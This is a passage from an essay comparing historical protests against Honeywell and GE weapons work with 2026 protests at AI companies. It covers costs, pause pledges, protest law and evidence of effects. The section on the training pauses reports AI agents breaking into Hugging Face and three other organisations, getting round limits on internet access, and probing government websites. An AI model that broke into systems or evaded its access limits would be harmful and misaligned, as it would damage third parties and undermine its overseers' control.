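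At a news conference that day, Honeywell's chief executive, Edson Spencer, said 18 years of protest had not affected the company's business decisions. Schroeder (1986), in *Honeywell annual meeting takes place, Marv Davidov and other protestors speak*, also reported the company's view that a strong defence was the way to bring peace. Many weapons designers at Livermore believed the same.

The protests influenced some employees. A young engineer quit and was among those arrested in October 1983. Bill Weinstein, a marketing writer, resigned the following year and told the protesters that they had made Honeywell "acknowledge that their business may be considered morally repugnant". Like Bill Perry at Livermore, he had worked on publicity, not on weapons. Nobody has shown that such resignations delayed a contract.

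Opposition had more practical effect when Honeywell needed a new weapons test site. Residents resisted two sites in Minnesota, and an alliance of white ranchers and Native Americans fought a third in the Black Hills of South Dakota, where the company had bought land in 1987. Honeywell never built a test range at any of the three sites. Most of the opposition came from local people, with help from the Honeywell Project.

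### Why Honeywell gave up weapons

In July 1989 Honeywell announced that it would cut 4,000 jobs, buy back shares and reduce its dependence on weapons. Its marine and defence business brought in about a fifth of its sales. The shares rose sharply on the news. The Los Angeles Times article *Honeywell Steers Course Away From Weapons* attributes the changes to the company's expectation of flat growth in defence and to an investor group's threat to seek control unless managers raised the share price. The article does not mention the protests.

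Simley and Stanfel, in *Alliant Techsystems Inc*, add that Honeywell's defence businesses had made huge losses in 1986 and 1988 because of cost overruns. James Renier, who succeeded Spencer in 1987, wanted to sell the weapons division, preferably to another defence contractor, but received no acceptable bid. In the autumn of 1990 he turned it into a separate company, Alliant Techsystems, and gave the shares to Honeywell's shareholders. Renier had once run Honeywell's aerospace and defence group, so he is unlikely to have been won over by the protesters.

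Other companies made similar decisions. Morton Thiokol, which made salt and rocket motors, split in two in 1989. Its managers thought the aerospace side was holding down the share price, according to the GAO (1990), the investigative arm of Congress.

Davidov still called the Honeywell Project a major factor. Mary Lou Ott, another veteran of the group, said Honeywell's managers "knew that their secret was out". But the secret had been out for 20 years, and the blockades had peaked in 1983. The losses and the takeover threat fit the timing much better. Honeywell's denial that protest mattered deserves little weight, because admitting that it did would have encouraged more protests. Embarrassment may have made managers more willing to part with the business, but pressure from investors would probably have been enough.

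### Hammers at King of Prussia

GE had faced a more drastic protest than any at Honeywell. On 9 September 1980 eight activists, including Kabat and the brothers Daniel and Philip Berrigan, entered its plant in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania. They hammered on two nose cones for nuclear warheads and poured blood on documents. The group and the movement that followed took the name Plowshares from the biblical prophecy that people will beat their swords into ploughshares.

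A jury convicted them in 1981, and the judge imposed prison terms of up to ten years. They had wanted to use a necessity defence, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled it out in 1985. After a decade of appeals, a court resentenced them to the time they had already served. GE could easily replace two nose cones, so the raid mattered mainly because other activists copied it or, like Davidov, resumed their own campaigns.

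### The boycott of GE

INFACT, which had run a six-year boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of baby milk, launched a boycott of General Electric (GE) on 12 June 1986, having chosen it from about a dozen makers of nuclear weapons. Unions, churches and health associations backed the boycott, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boycott Launched to Halt GE Nuclear Arms Production*. INFACT said GE worked on more nuclear weapons systems than any other company. According to Multinational Monitor's *General Electric* (1988), GE was also the largest consumer-products company in military production, which made it unusually easy to boycott.

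GE replied that it was delivering what a democratic government had ordered, and that anyone who disliked nuclear policy should complain to the government. INFACT thought this understated GE's influence. Its director at the time, Kathryn Mulvey, said in Multinational Monitor's *GE Can Be Beat* (2001) that GE had been "generating those government orders behind the scenes" by lobbying and giving money to members of the armed services committees. GE also had a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on its board. The case for targeting a supplier depends heavily on who is right, because GE's departure might reduce the number of weapons built if GE had created demand for them, but another supplier could step in if GE had only filled orders.

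The campaign put particular pressure on GE's medical equipment division. A hospital that bought another company's scanner could cost GE millions, compared with a few dollars a year for a household that boycotted its light bulbs. Many hospitals also belonged to churches that opposed nuclear weapons. GE refused to meet INFACT, but its chief executive, Jack Welch, flew to Philadelphia by helicopter to see religious orders that supported the boycott. Guido Reichstadter, who sought a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive but never got one, had no comparable purchases to withhold.

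INFACT's best publicity came in March 1992, when its film about GE, *Deadly Deception*, won an Academy Award and the director, Debra Chasnoff, called for the boycott on live television.

### What the boycott cost

By early 1989 more than 270,000 people had signed pledges to boycott GE. According to Multinational Monitor's *Behind the Lines* (1989), INFACT estimated that over 3 million were taking part. INFACT later raised its estimate to 4 million. Only the pledges could be counted, and signing one did not prove that a person had changed what they bought.

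An activist writing in FAIR's *The GE Boycott* put GE's reported loss at $60 million by late 1990, mostly in hospital sales. Mulvey said INFACT had documented at least $75 million in lost medical sales by the end of the boycott. She thought the full cost was "in the hundreds of millions" but gave no supporting figures, and there seems to be no independent total. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging provides some outside evidence that the boycott hurt GE. Its 1993 article *GE boycott ends, victory declared* reported that the company's medical division had been hit hardest. But an earlier article, *Oscar kicks GE boycott effort*, reported that by about 1990 INFACT could list only five hospitals that had switched from GE.

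Even the documented $75 million in lost sales, spread over nearly seven years, was a tiny fraction of GE's revenue, which was about $60 billion a year by 1992. The aerospace division made a profit of $655 million in 1991 alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Martin Marietta Reportedly to Acquire Part of GE Aerospace Division* (1992). GE's lost profit was also smaller than its lost sales, because it did not have to pay to build the scanners it failed to sell.

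Mulvey said GE had increased its image advertising by 400% in the first four years and trained staff to answer boycotters. If so, its managers took the campaign more seriously than they admitted, though GE could have had other reasons to advertise.

### Why GE sold

In November 1992 GE agreed to sell its aerospace division to Martin Marietta, a defence company, for $3.05 billion. Kramer (1992), in *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi*, linked the sale to Welch's rule that every GE business must be first or second in its market or have a way of getting there. A GE spokesman acknowledged that the defence industry's poor prospects were also a factor. The Cold War was over, and General Dynamics, which sold few consumer products that people could boycott, was also getting rid of weapons units (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

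INFACT ended the boycott when the sale closed in April 1993. *Boycott stops GE's nuclear weapons business* (1993), by INFACT's successor, Corporate Accountability, gives the campaign the credit. Hartung (2024), in *The Military Industrial Complex and Corporate Accountability*, written with the same organisation, says only that the boycott "helped".

Mulvey's best argument is that GE could have expanded in a shrinking market. The analyst George Podrasky similarly said in *Martin Marietta Buying GE Aerospace Unit* that defence companies were either leaving the business or buying a bigger share of it. So falling budgets do not fully explain why GE sold. The boycott may have made selling a little more attractive. But GE took $1 billion of the price in Martin Marietta preferred stock and got two board seats, which is an odd choice for a company trying to escape its association with weapons. It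 held the stock until 1997, when Martin Marietta was already part of Lockheed Martin.

### The same weapons under new owners

Even the campaigners admitted that General Electric's (GE's) work on nuclear components had moved to Martin Marietta (Burch, 1993). In *General Electric on parole*, Burch wrote that there was reason for "rejoicing in the streets", but he called the sale an easy concession for GE, which had not stopped lobbying for weapons.

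In Minnesota, Alliant started as the Pentagon's 17th largest contractor. In the mid-1990s it bought a business that made rocket motors for strategic nuclear missiles. It was still making cluster bombs in 2003, according to Mahon, who wrote in the Minnesota Daily that its Pentagon contracts for the previous year had totaled $674 million. Honeywell's name also returned to the nuclear business when AlliedSignal, which ran a government plant making bomb parts in Kansas City, agreed to buy Honeywell in 1999 and took its name. CovertAction Magazine's *The Military Industrial Academic Complex* (2021), an activist source, says the combined company makes 85% of the non-nuclear components of American nuclear bombs.

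The government also tried to avoid relying on a single supplier. When Alliant tried to buy the ammunition business of a rival, Olin, in 1992, the Federal Trade Commission opposed the deal because it would have left the Pentagon with one supplier of some munitions. A campaign against one company therefore faces a buyer that tries to keep another available. At Greenham, no new owner could take over the missiles because the governments that controlled them had agreed to destroy them.

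Simley and Stanfel report that the US weapons procurement budget fell by more than half between 1985 and 1993, but most of that drop happened while GE was still in the business, so GE's departure cannot have been the cause. The protesters had also hoped that companies would convert to civilian production without job losses, which did not happen. Alliant went from 8,300 employees in 1990 to fewer than 4,000 in 1993. Martin Marietta announced about 11,000 job cuts in 1993, and Honeywell's former weapons plant in St. Louis Park was demolished in 1996.

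Cluster bombs are a partial exception. Former members of the Honeywell Project held a vigil outside Alliant's headquarters every Wednesday from 1996 to 2011. Northrop Grumman bought Alliant's weapons business in 2018 and said three years later that it had stopped making cluster bombs because investors were worried about human rights. By then more than 100 countries had joined a 2008 treaty banning them, but the United States had not. The stigma against cluster bombs applied to whichever company made them, unlike a boycott of GE. Northrop Grumman still makes other weapons outside Minneapolis, and protesters blockaded its site in the suburb of Plymouth in February 2024.

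## How a company target changes the demands and the pressure

General Electric could sell its weapons business, but it could not stop the US government from buying the same parts from the next owner. Protesters at AI offices face a similar difficulty. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped training new models, its rivals could carry on. In other ways a company is easier to pressure than a missile base, because it has staff who can resign, customers who can leave and sometimes a reputation for safety to protect.

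### The cases side by side

| | Greenham Common | Livermore | Honeywell and GE | AI company offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can grant the demand | The US and Soviet governments | The president and Congress, or the county for the prisoners' terms | Managers for one company, the government for the weapons | Managers for one company, governments for the industry |
| What the target fears | Losing votes and splitting NATO | Delays, resignations, the cost of mass arrests | Lost sales, bad publicity, a low share price | Falling behind rivals, losing researchers, looking hypocritical |
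| What the site does | Houses the missiles | Designs the warheads | Runs the business or makes parts | Houses managers and researchers |
| Which law applies | Military byelaws, rights of common | Traffic and obstruction laws | Trespass law | Trespass law indoors, speech rights on the pavement |
| Who is watching | Voters, the press, both superpowers | Scientists, the university, the press | Customers, shareholders, employees | Employees, investors, customers, legislators |
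| How outsiders could check compliance | Inspectors count missiles | They can detect test explosions but not design work | A sale is public, but the new owner may continue | Nobody has agreed a method |

Blockading an AI company's office interrupts only the people who work there, because the models run in distant data centres. The women at Greenham Common, by contrast, could disrupt a missile exercise by stopping a convoy on the road.

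Few people inside an AI company can grant a demand. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, describes a special share that gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. An investor group helped push Honeywell out of weapons by threatening to seek control, but outside shareholders could not outvote Anthropic's founders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects. If they chose to pause, they could therefore probably defend the decision in court.

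### Disruption and concession costs

The political scientist Joseph Luders studied why some targets of the American civil rights movement gave in and others held out. Luders (2012), in the *Conclusion* to his book on the subject, argues that the answer generally depends on the relative size of two costs. The disruption cost is what a target loses while the protest continues, and the concession cost is what it would lose by granting the demand. A target tends to yield when continued disruption costs more than the concession. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four responses he predicts:

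| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low disruption cost | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: refuses firmly |
| High disruption cost | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: switches between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

The Livermore jail stay of 1983 fits the model well. The county was paying $20,000 a day for tents and could end the expense by dropping its demand for probation, a small concession. Honeywell is a less obvious case, because its blockades had shrunk long before it gave up most of its weapons business. The disruption cost had not risen, but the concession cost had fallen sharply because the defence businesses had made huge losses and investors wanted change.

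Luders estimates the costs of each demand separately, because meeting one may cost a target little while meeting another may ruin it. This difference helps explain why Google gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access to a model but kept training new ones.

The model works less well for people who act on conviction. Turner and De Fazio tested it on Northern Ireland in 1968, where William Craig, the home affairs minister, faced both civil rights marches and threats of loyalist retaliation. Under the model, high costs either way should have made him vacillate. But he resisted throughout, lost his cabinet post and went on opposing the movement for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model also needs to count ideological and emotional costs.

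An AI executive's convictions could make him more or less willing to agree to a pause. An executive who believes the world is safer if his company leads will refuse a pause even when the company can afford it, while one who fears human extinction might accept a larger loss than makes financial sense.

The reasoning can also become circular, because anyone can explain a refusal afterwards by saying that the concession must have been expensive. Luders avoided this by using internal documents and interviews. Outsiders have no comparable records of how the AI companies discussed the protests, so published accounts are the best substitute.

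### What a blocked door costs Anthropic

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion between July and September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). At that rate, it would bring in $67.8 billion a year, or $186 million a day. A one-day blockade would cost the company far less than that, because customers would keep using and paying for its Claude models over the internet. The company would lose some of its employees' working time.

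| Item | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | Reported | $16.96 billion |
| Annual run rate | Arithmetic: four times the quarter | $67.8 billion |
| Revenue per day | Arithmetic: run rate divided by 365 | $186 million |
| One employee's lost day | Assumption: $500,000 a year over 250 working days | $2,000 |
| All 5,300 employees lose a day | Arithmetic, using the reported headcount | $10.6 million |
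| 1,000 employees lose two hours of an eight-hour day | Assumption and arithmetic | $0.5 million |
| A year's loss from pausing alone | Assumption: customers who switch to rivals take 10% of the run rate | $6.8 billion |

On these figures, protesters would have to stop the entire staff from working for about 640 days to match the cost of pausing alone. A two-hour delay for 1,000 people is much more realistic, but protesters would have to cause more than 13,000 such delays. The 10% is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if the figure were much smaller.

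A day's wages understate the harm from a blockade if a day's research is worth more than a day's pay, as it may be in a close race. But a pause would then also do more harm, since it would delay research by months, while a blockade delays it by a day at most.

Anthropic's contracts add to the cost of a pause. It had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That one-year sum is slightly more than the run rate. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter commentary on the prospectus, quotes reporting that the company cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts. It therefore could not save much by pausing. Anthropic would not go bankrupt straight away, because it had about $131 billion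 in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and could use the idle computers to serve customers.

In the same commentary's reading, the prospectus says that Anthropic plans to automate its own research and will lose to its rivals if it fails. If the company believes this, protesters who ask it to give up recursive self-improvement (RSI) are asking it to abandon its central business plan. In that case, Luders's model predicts firm resistance, and Anthropic has conceded nothing to the protesters.

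A company can evidently accept shorter delays. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. It did so without waiting for anyone else, which weakens any claim that competition prevents it from delaying at all.

### How a conditional pledge lowers the price

Michaël Trazzi's group demands a conditional pause pledge, which lets a company keep training for as long as its rivals do, so it doesn't fall behind. If they all stop, the company loses the revenue that better models would have brought, but so do its rivals.

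To illustrate with two invented percentages, suppose a pause by every company would cost Anthropic 2% of its run rate over a year, or about $1.4 billion, and has a 5% chance of happening. The expected cost of the pledge is then about $68 million, a hundredth of the assumed cost of Anthropic pausing by itself.

A company gives up little by making the pledge, mainly because the condition will probably never be met, which also makes the pledge of little use to the protesters. Its defenders can answer that the 5% is not fixed. If every company would rather pause together than race, only doubt about the others keeps them racing, and each public promise reduces that doubt. But any company that would rather keep training while the others pause has a reason to sign and then cheat.

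Anthropic's public position is already close to a conditional pledge. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators inside its offices whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only with the rest of the industry. itbb reports in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that Anthropic's research institute recommended keeping "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" in June, three days after the company had confidentially filed to go public. Keeping the option open does not commit Anthropic to using it, and a signed pledge would do so only if it were precisely worded.

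A conditional pledge to pause is hard to word because it has to specify which companies count as main competitors, how large a training run has to be to break the pause, and whether a company may keep improving a finished model. Without those details, any signatory could claim that the condition had not been met or that its work fell outside the pledge. Rivals who negotiated these details might also need protection from antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production.

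Checking that companies have kept a pledge to pause is even harder, because they can use the same kinds of chips to train a new model and to answer customers' questions. A busy data centre therefore does not prove that anyone has broken the pledge. Evaluators inside every company with access to its computing records might be able to tell the two uses apart, but if only one company admits them, they can confirm only that company's pause.

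The pledge also depends on companies in other countries. According to Tom's Hardware, supporters of RSI argue that if one country's laboratories stop, another's will continue. A Chinese developer that broke its word would release the American companies from the pledge, even if they had all kept theirs. A pledge that named only American companies would be easier to trigger, but it would expose them to the loss the condition is meant to prevent.

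A company can withdraw even a clear promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and adopted nonbinding plans instead. A court would probably not enforce a promise made to protesters.

The marchers of November 2026 wanted a treaty banning superintelligence, which only states can make. In the United States, the president would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Governments could then write the ban into national law, send inspectors into data centres, control chip sales and prosecute executives who lied. A company's new chief executive could not cancel the ban. Governments would still have to agree on what to count, which would be harder for training runs than it was for missiles. They would also have to want a treaty, and Tom's Hardware doubts that the United States and China do.

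### Jacob Coxon and the employees

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, spent three years at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic. At OpenAI he worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The State of AI reports that he had joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety, and that he told the Wall Street Journal its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

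He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self‑improving superintelligence". On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to protesters outside its headquarters. IBTimes UK reported that he dismissed the excitement about the share sale, telling the media, "It literally doesn't matter whether they invest". He thought Anthropic was among the few organisations that might achieve recursive self-improvement by 2027.

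The best-known people to quit over the protests at Livermore and Honeywell had worked in publicity. But Coxon had helped build AI models, so he could describe the danger as someone who knew the work. His resignation made news around the world, and PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups jumped that week. Soldiers at a missile base cannot simply resign like this when they lose faith in a weapon.

But one researcher's departure does little to slow a company of 5,300 people, and leaving is expensive for those who might follow. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares had fully vested, so he gave up some of them. Most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires on the day he spoke outside their office, according to Boursorama (2026). He still held shares in OpenAI, which he had called "blood money" at Stanford University ten days earlier while admitting that he liked money. After people mocked him online,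 he promised to give the proceeds to AI safety groups, The Standard reports. The episode made him an easier target for critics, but it had no bearing on whether he was right about RSI.

Staff can also use their influence without resigning. Anthropic's employees receive a special class of shares that lets them vote on limited matters, and thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. Protesters who persuade employees might therefore affect how the company is governed, but only if the founders agree.

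The employees whom protesters most want to reach may have less bargaining power in a few years than they do now. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express. People still direct that work, and mass resignations would hurt the company now, but it will need fewer employees if recursive self-improvement succeeds.

### Customers and reputation

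Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). If each paid an equal share, losing one would cost Anthropic about $3.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, or roughly $9 million a day. That is nearly as much as stopping the whole staff from working would cost, and the loss would continue after the protest ended.

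GE's opponents had a similar opportunity with hospitals, which could buy good scanners from other manufacturers. But a business that leaves Anthropic will probably buy from OpenAI or Google, companies the protesters also want to stop. Many customers want more capable models and have no reason to support a pause. Coxon himself told ordinary users to keep using chatbots, which he called useful.

By June 2026 the US Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was unrelated to the protests. Anthropic's total revenue still rose by 47% in the following quarter, so the effect of a boycott by a few thousand households would be too small to notice.

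Anthropic's reputation for safety gives protesters another way to apply pressure. The sociologist Sarah Soule (2021) lists visibility, hypocrisy and receptivity among the things activists consider when choosing a company, and Anthropic has all three to some degree. It is famous, it builds the technology it warns about, and some of its staff are worried too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus also lists Amodei's reputation as a business risk.

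That reputation helps Anthropic recruit people like Coxon, so losing it would matter. However, a company that has told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is hard to embarrass by repeating the warning. Protesters can do more damage by showing that a company has broken a specific promise, as PauseAI tried to do with Google.

### The pavement and the lobby

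The First Amendment to the US constitution prevents federal, state and local governments from silencing people because of what they say, but it does not require private owners to let people speak in their buildings. In Hudgens v. NLRB (1976), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not give strikers a right to picket inside a privately owned shopping centre.

California gives protesters more protection on private property. Its Supreme Court decided in Robins v. Pruneyard Shopping Center (1979) that the state constitution protects peaceful petitioning in some large shopping centres, because they have become public meeting places. The court later refused to extend this protection to a private apartment complex that was not freely open to the public. An office lobby with a guard at the desk looks more like the apartment complex.

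On public pavements, the authorities can limit noise and stop people blocking the way, but they may not choose which opinions to allow. The police applied this distinction at Anthropic on 19 November. They arrested four people who had blocked the lobby doors, including Guido Reichstadter, and then formed a wall in front of the entrance. Members of Stop AI went on holding signs and walking around the building (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

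The First Amendment still binds the police when they act for a landlord. They could enforce the trespass law because it applies to anyone who blocks a door, whatever their beliefs, but they could not have cleared the pavement just because the landlord disliked the signs. Katsuyama reports that the building's owner had asked for the arrests, which may have spared Anthropic some bad publicity over the arrest of its critics.

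Wynd Kaufmyn can raise free-speech arguments against the judge's order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters because a court order is an act of government. She could not raise those arguments against OpenAI, a private company, for refusing to let her in.

Government ownership does not guarantee access either. In Greer v. Spock (1976), the Supreme Court let an army base bar political candidates from campaigning there. Britain has different free-speech law, but the outcome on private land is often the same. In Appleby v United Kingdom (2003), the European Court of Human Rights found that campaigners had no right to collect signatures in a privately owned shopping centre when they had other ways to reach the public.

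### Is a company's office the best place to reach a government?

By the autumn of 2026, many protesters were targeting AI companies to put pressure on governments. For example, the crowd at Anthropic on 19 November urged the authorities to control AI development, according to Africanews' *US* (2026).

The historian Kevin Young (2024) gives one of the best arguments for proxy targets. He thinks the civil rights movement won the Civil Rights Act of 1964 by hurting white business owners. Boycotts in Montgomery, Birmingham and many smaller places cost them so much that they came to support integration. *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes*, by Banerjee, Young and Schwartz, studied how the federal government distributed anti-poverty money in the South between 1965 and 1968. It also found that disrupting business opponents was effective, although most scholars and activists stress pressure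 on officials.

These studies offer more support for disruption that costs the target money than for rallies. A shop in Birmingham lost sales every day that Black customers stayed away, and its owner could desegregate his own counter. Anthropic loses almost nothing when 100 people gather on the pavement, and it cannot make anyone else pause AI development.

Walker, Martin and McCarthy (2008), in *Confronting the State, the Corporation, and the Academy*, suggest another reason why protesters choose companies. They studied protests reported in the New York Times between 1960 and 1990 and found strong evidence that a protest's target shapes its form. They considered where each kind of target is vulnerable and how it can respond, whether by repressing protest, facilitating it or making it routine.

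A government can do all three, for example by making arrests, issuing permits and inviting critics to hearings. The yearly demonstration at Honeywell shows that protest at a company can become routine too. But AI companies offer their critics no hearing or vote, so people who cannot get a meeting with a chief executive may be more tempted to block his door, even when they think a legislature should decide. The study explains the form of protests and does not test whether protesting at a company is a good way to influence a government.

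Another argument for protesting at the office is that employees and reporters are close by, and that AI companies have access to politicians that a small group lacks. INFACT made the same argument about GE, which it accused of lobbying for the weapons orders it then filled. If AI companies help write the rules, protesters have reason to address them.

The case against targeting the company is that Amodei had already called for a slowdown, so more pressure on him may only produce another statement for the government to ignore. A company also pays much closer attention to officials than to marchers. Fortune reports that when the government imposed an export control on Anthropic in June, the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue against it. Reichstadter fasted outside its office for 30 days without getting a meeting. In August, Kaufmyn said Stop AI had turned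 to the legislators in City Hall.

Coxon combined the two views. He said "the companies are the problem", but he wanted Anthropic to lobby governments for a ban on RSI. Lobbying is a sensible demand to make of a proxy target because one company can do it without waiting for its rivals or halting its research.

How much a demand would cost a company depends on its wording. Elliot Callender's demand that Anthropic spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying would use more than $100 billion of the cash and short-term investments the company held in June. Publicly supporting a particular bill would cost Anthropic far less, and anyone could check whether it had done so.

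## What the evidence says about the effects

Protests at AI offices might affect company policy, staff behaviour, public opinion, recruitment or government action. Only recruitment has regular figures, which PauseAI reports itself. For the other four, people mostly have to infer effects from the timing of events, and the timing of events in 2026 is easy to misinterpret.

### The training pauses of 2026

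In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training for a few weeks. Marchers had been calling for a pause since February, but the companies cited security incidents as the reason.

Between 11 and 13 July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

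Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Protest | Incident or warning | Company decision or statement |
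|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | About 300 march in London | – | – |
| 21 March | Up to 200 march in San Francisco | – | – |
| 11 July | Between 200 and 400 march in San Francisco | OpenAI's agents begin their attack on Hugging Face | – |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | – |
| 30 July | – | Anthropic discloses three break-ins | – |
| 18 August | – | – | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
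| 31 August | – | – | Anthropic announces its own partial pause |
| 8 September | PauseAI protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | – |
| 12 September | – | – | Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Altman agrees |
| 17 September | Dozens march in San Francisco | – | – |
| 20–25 September | – | An OpenAI agent gets round limits on its internet access | OpenAI pauses more training |

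The biggest San Francisco march and the attack on Hugging Face began on the same Saturday. The marchers outside OpenAI's headquarters could not have known about the attack, and OpenAI took nine days to trace it to its own agents. A chart of protests and pauses would make it look as if the march led to a pause within about five weeks, even if the attack was the real cause.

The pauses also looked more like a response to the break-ins than to the marchers. Each company stopped work related to what had gone wrong, for a limited time and without waiting for anyone else. Michaël Trazzi's group had instead asked for a conditional pause pledge.

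OpenAI's further pause in late September covered most work in which its strongest models use outside tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Neither report mentions a protest, and the march three days earlier had drawn only dozens of people.

There is a stronger case that the protesters influenced what the chief executives said. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking global cooperation. Marchers outside his office in March and July had asked for something close to the coordinated pace. But he had warned about AI for years, and he published the essay after a summer of break-ins and four days after Coxon's resignation.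 The San Francisco march on 17 September came too late to have influenced the essay.

Demis Hassabis's support for a pause in principle has a similar history. According to Financial Express, he answered "I think so" when a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause in January. The London fasts had ended almost four months earlier. They may have prompted the journalist's question, which would count as influence through the press. The journalist could easily confirm or deny this.

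### What would show that protest contributed

The most convincing evidence would be a record, written at the time, of managers discussing a protest before making a decision. Historians have something close to that for the 1981 zero option, in Ronald Reagan's recollection that Europeans were protesting in the streets. Such evidence about AI companies could come from former employees or a lawsuit. If the case that four non-profits filed in November goes ahead, the companies might have to hand over internal records, though the judge could limit these to records relevant to the claims.

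An unusual demand would also make a protest's effect easier to identify. If Anthropic put the heading "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, Elliot Callender's fast would be the obvious explanation, because few other people have asked for those words. Google's decision to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro is much harder to attribute to protest, because others besides PauseAI were pressing for more openness.

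Researchers could also compare companies. If several companies had the same kind of security failure and only those with protesters outside stopped training, protest would be a plausible cause. But there are only a few frontier companies, and activists choose the ones that are nearby, famous or open to persuasion, so those companies may have been more likely to stop anyway.

A sympathetic statement is weak evidence of a concession. McDonnell and King, who studied companies facing boycotts, describe "prosocial claims", which advertise a company's good values without addressing the activists' complaint. These claims protect the company's image by diluting the criticism. A company that says it takes safety seriously may be making this kind of claim. Amodei went further in his essay by committing Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, and outsiders can check whether they arrive.

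### Share prices after protests

Research on older protests offers firmer numbers. In 2007 the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule published a study of 342 protests against publicly traded American companies, all reported in the New York Times between 1962 and 1990. The most common subjects were labour disputes (67 protests) and nuclear threats and safety (38).

For each company, King and Soule used 239 earlier days of share prices to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. They then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern around the protest. Their main measure began 20 days before the protest, because activists often announce their plans and news can leak.

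| Days measured | All 342 protests | 274 protests with no other major company news |
|---|---|---|
| 20 before to 5 after | −1.03% | −0.40% |
| 5 before to 5 after | −0.49% | −0.24% |
| The day before and the day itself | −0.27% | −0.30% |

All these average falls were statistically significant, though the two-day fall for all protests was only narrowly so. The right-hand column is the fairer test because it leaves out companies that were also announcing results, layoffs or mergers. Even in that column, a share price may have fallen for a reason that also attracted the protesters. King and Soule found that activists tended to choose large companies that were performing badly. Adjusting for this barely changed their results, but such adjustments cannot account for every reason of this kind.

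They then compared 255 of the protests to see what made the fall larger. Returns were about 4 percentage points lower after protests about workers, and about 5.6 points lower after protests about consumers, than after protests on other subjects. They were a further 0.1 points lower for each extra paragraph in the New York Times, or 2 points lower for a story of 28 paragraphs than for one of eight. Neither crowd size nor a boycott had a clear effect. Companies that had been in the news a lot before the protest lost less, probably because investors already knew their faults.

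These results suggest that protests about extinction would move AI shares less than protests about jobs or harm to customers, and that a famous company such as Anthropic is fairly well protected from these effects. Even so, a 0.4% fall from Anthropic's value when it listed, about $1.7 trillion, would be a loss of nearly $7 billion. That would be a paper loss for shareholders, who cannot outvote the founders. It might worry employees more, because many hold shares.

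Nobody can yet run this test on Anthropic, because King and Soule's method needs about a year of earlier share prices, which Anthropic will not have until around the end of 2027. Even then, researchers will not be able to test the effect of the protests on 19 November 2026, because those protests coincided with the listing.

The findings apply poorly to companies without publicly traded shares, such as OpenAI when Stop AI chained its doors. Investors in such a company can still worry about a protest, but they don't set a new share price every day, and they often know much more about the business than newspaper readers do. Researchers could study protests at Google DeepMind because its parent company, Alphabet, has been publicly traded for many years. But Alphabet's share price depends on advertising and cloud computing as well as AI, and a protest by a few dozen people in King's Cross would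 probably have no detectable effect on it.

### Which boycotts won concessions

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined whether companies conceded to boycotts, which a fall in share price does not show. It covered boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a great deal of media attention, and that attention mattered more if the company's reputation had already declined.

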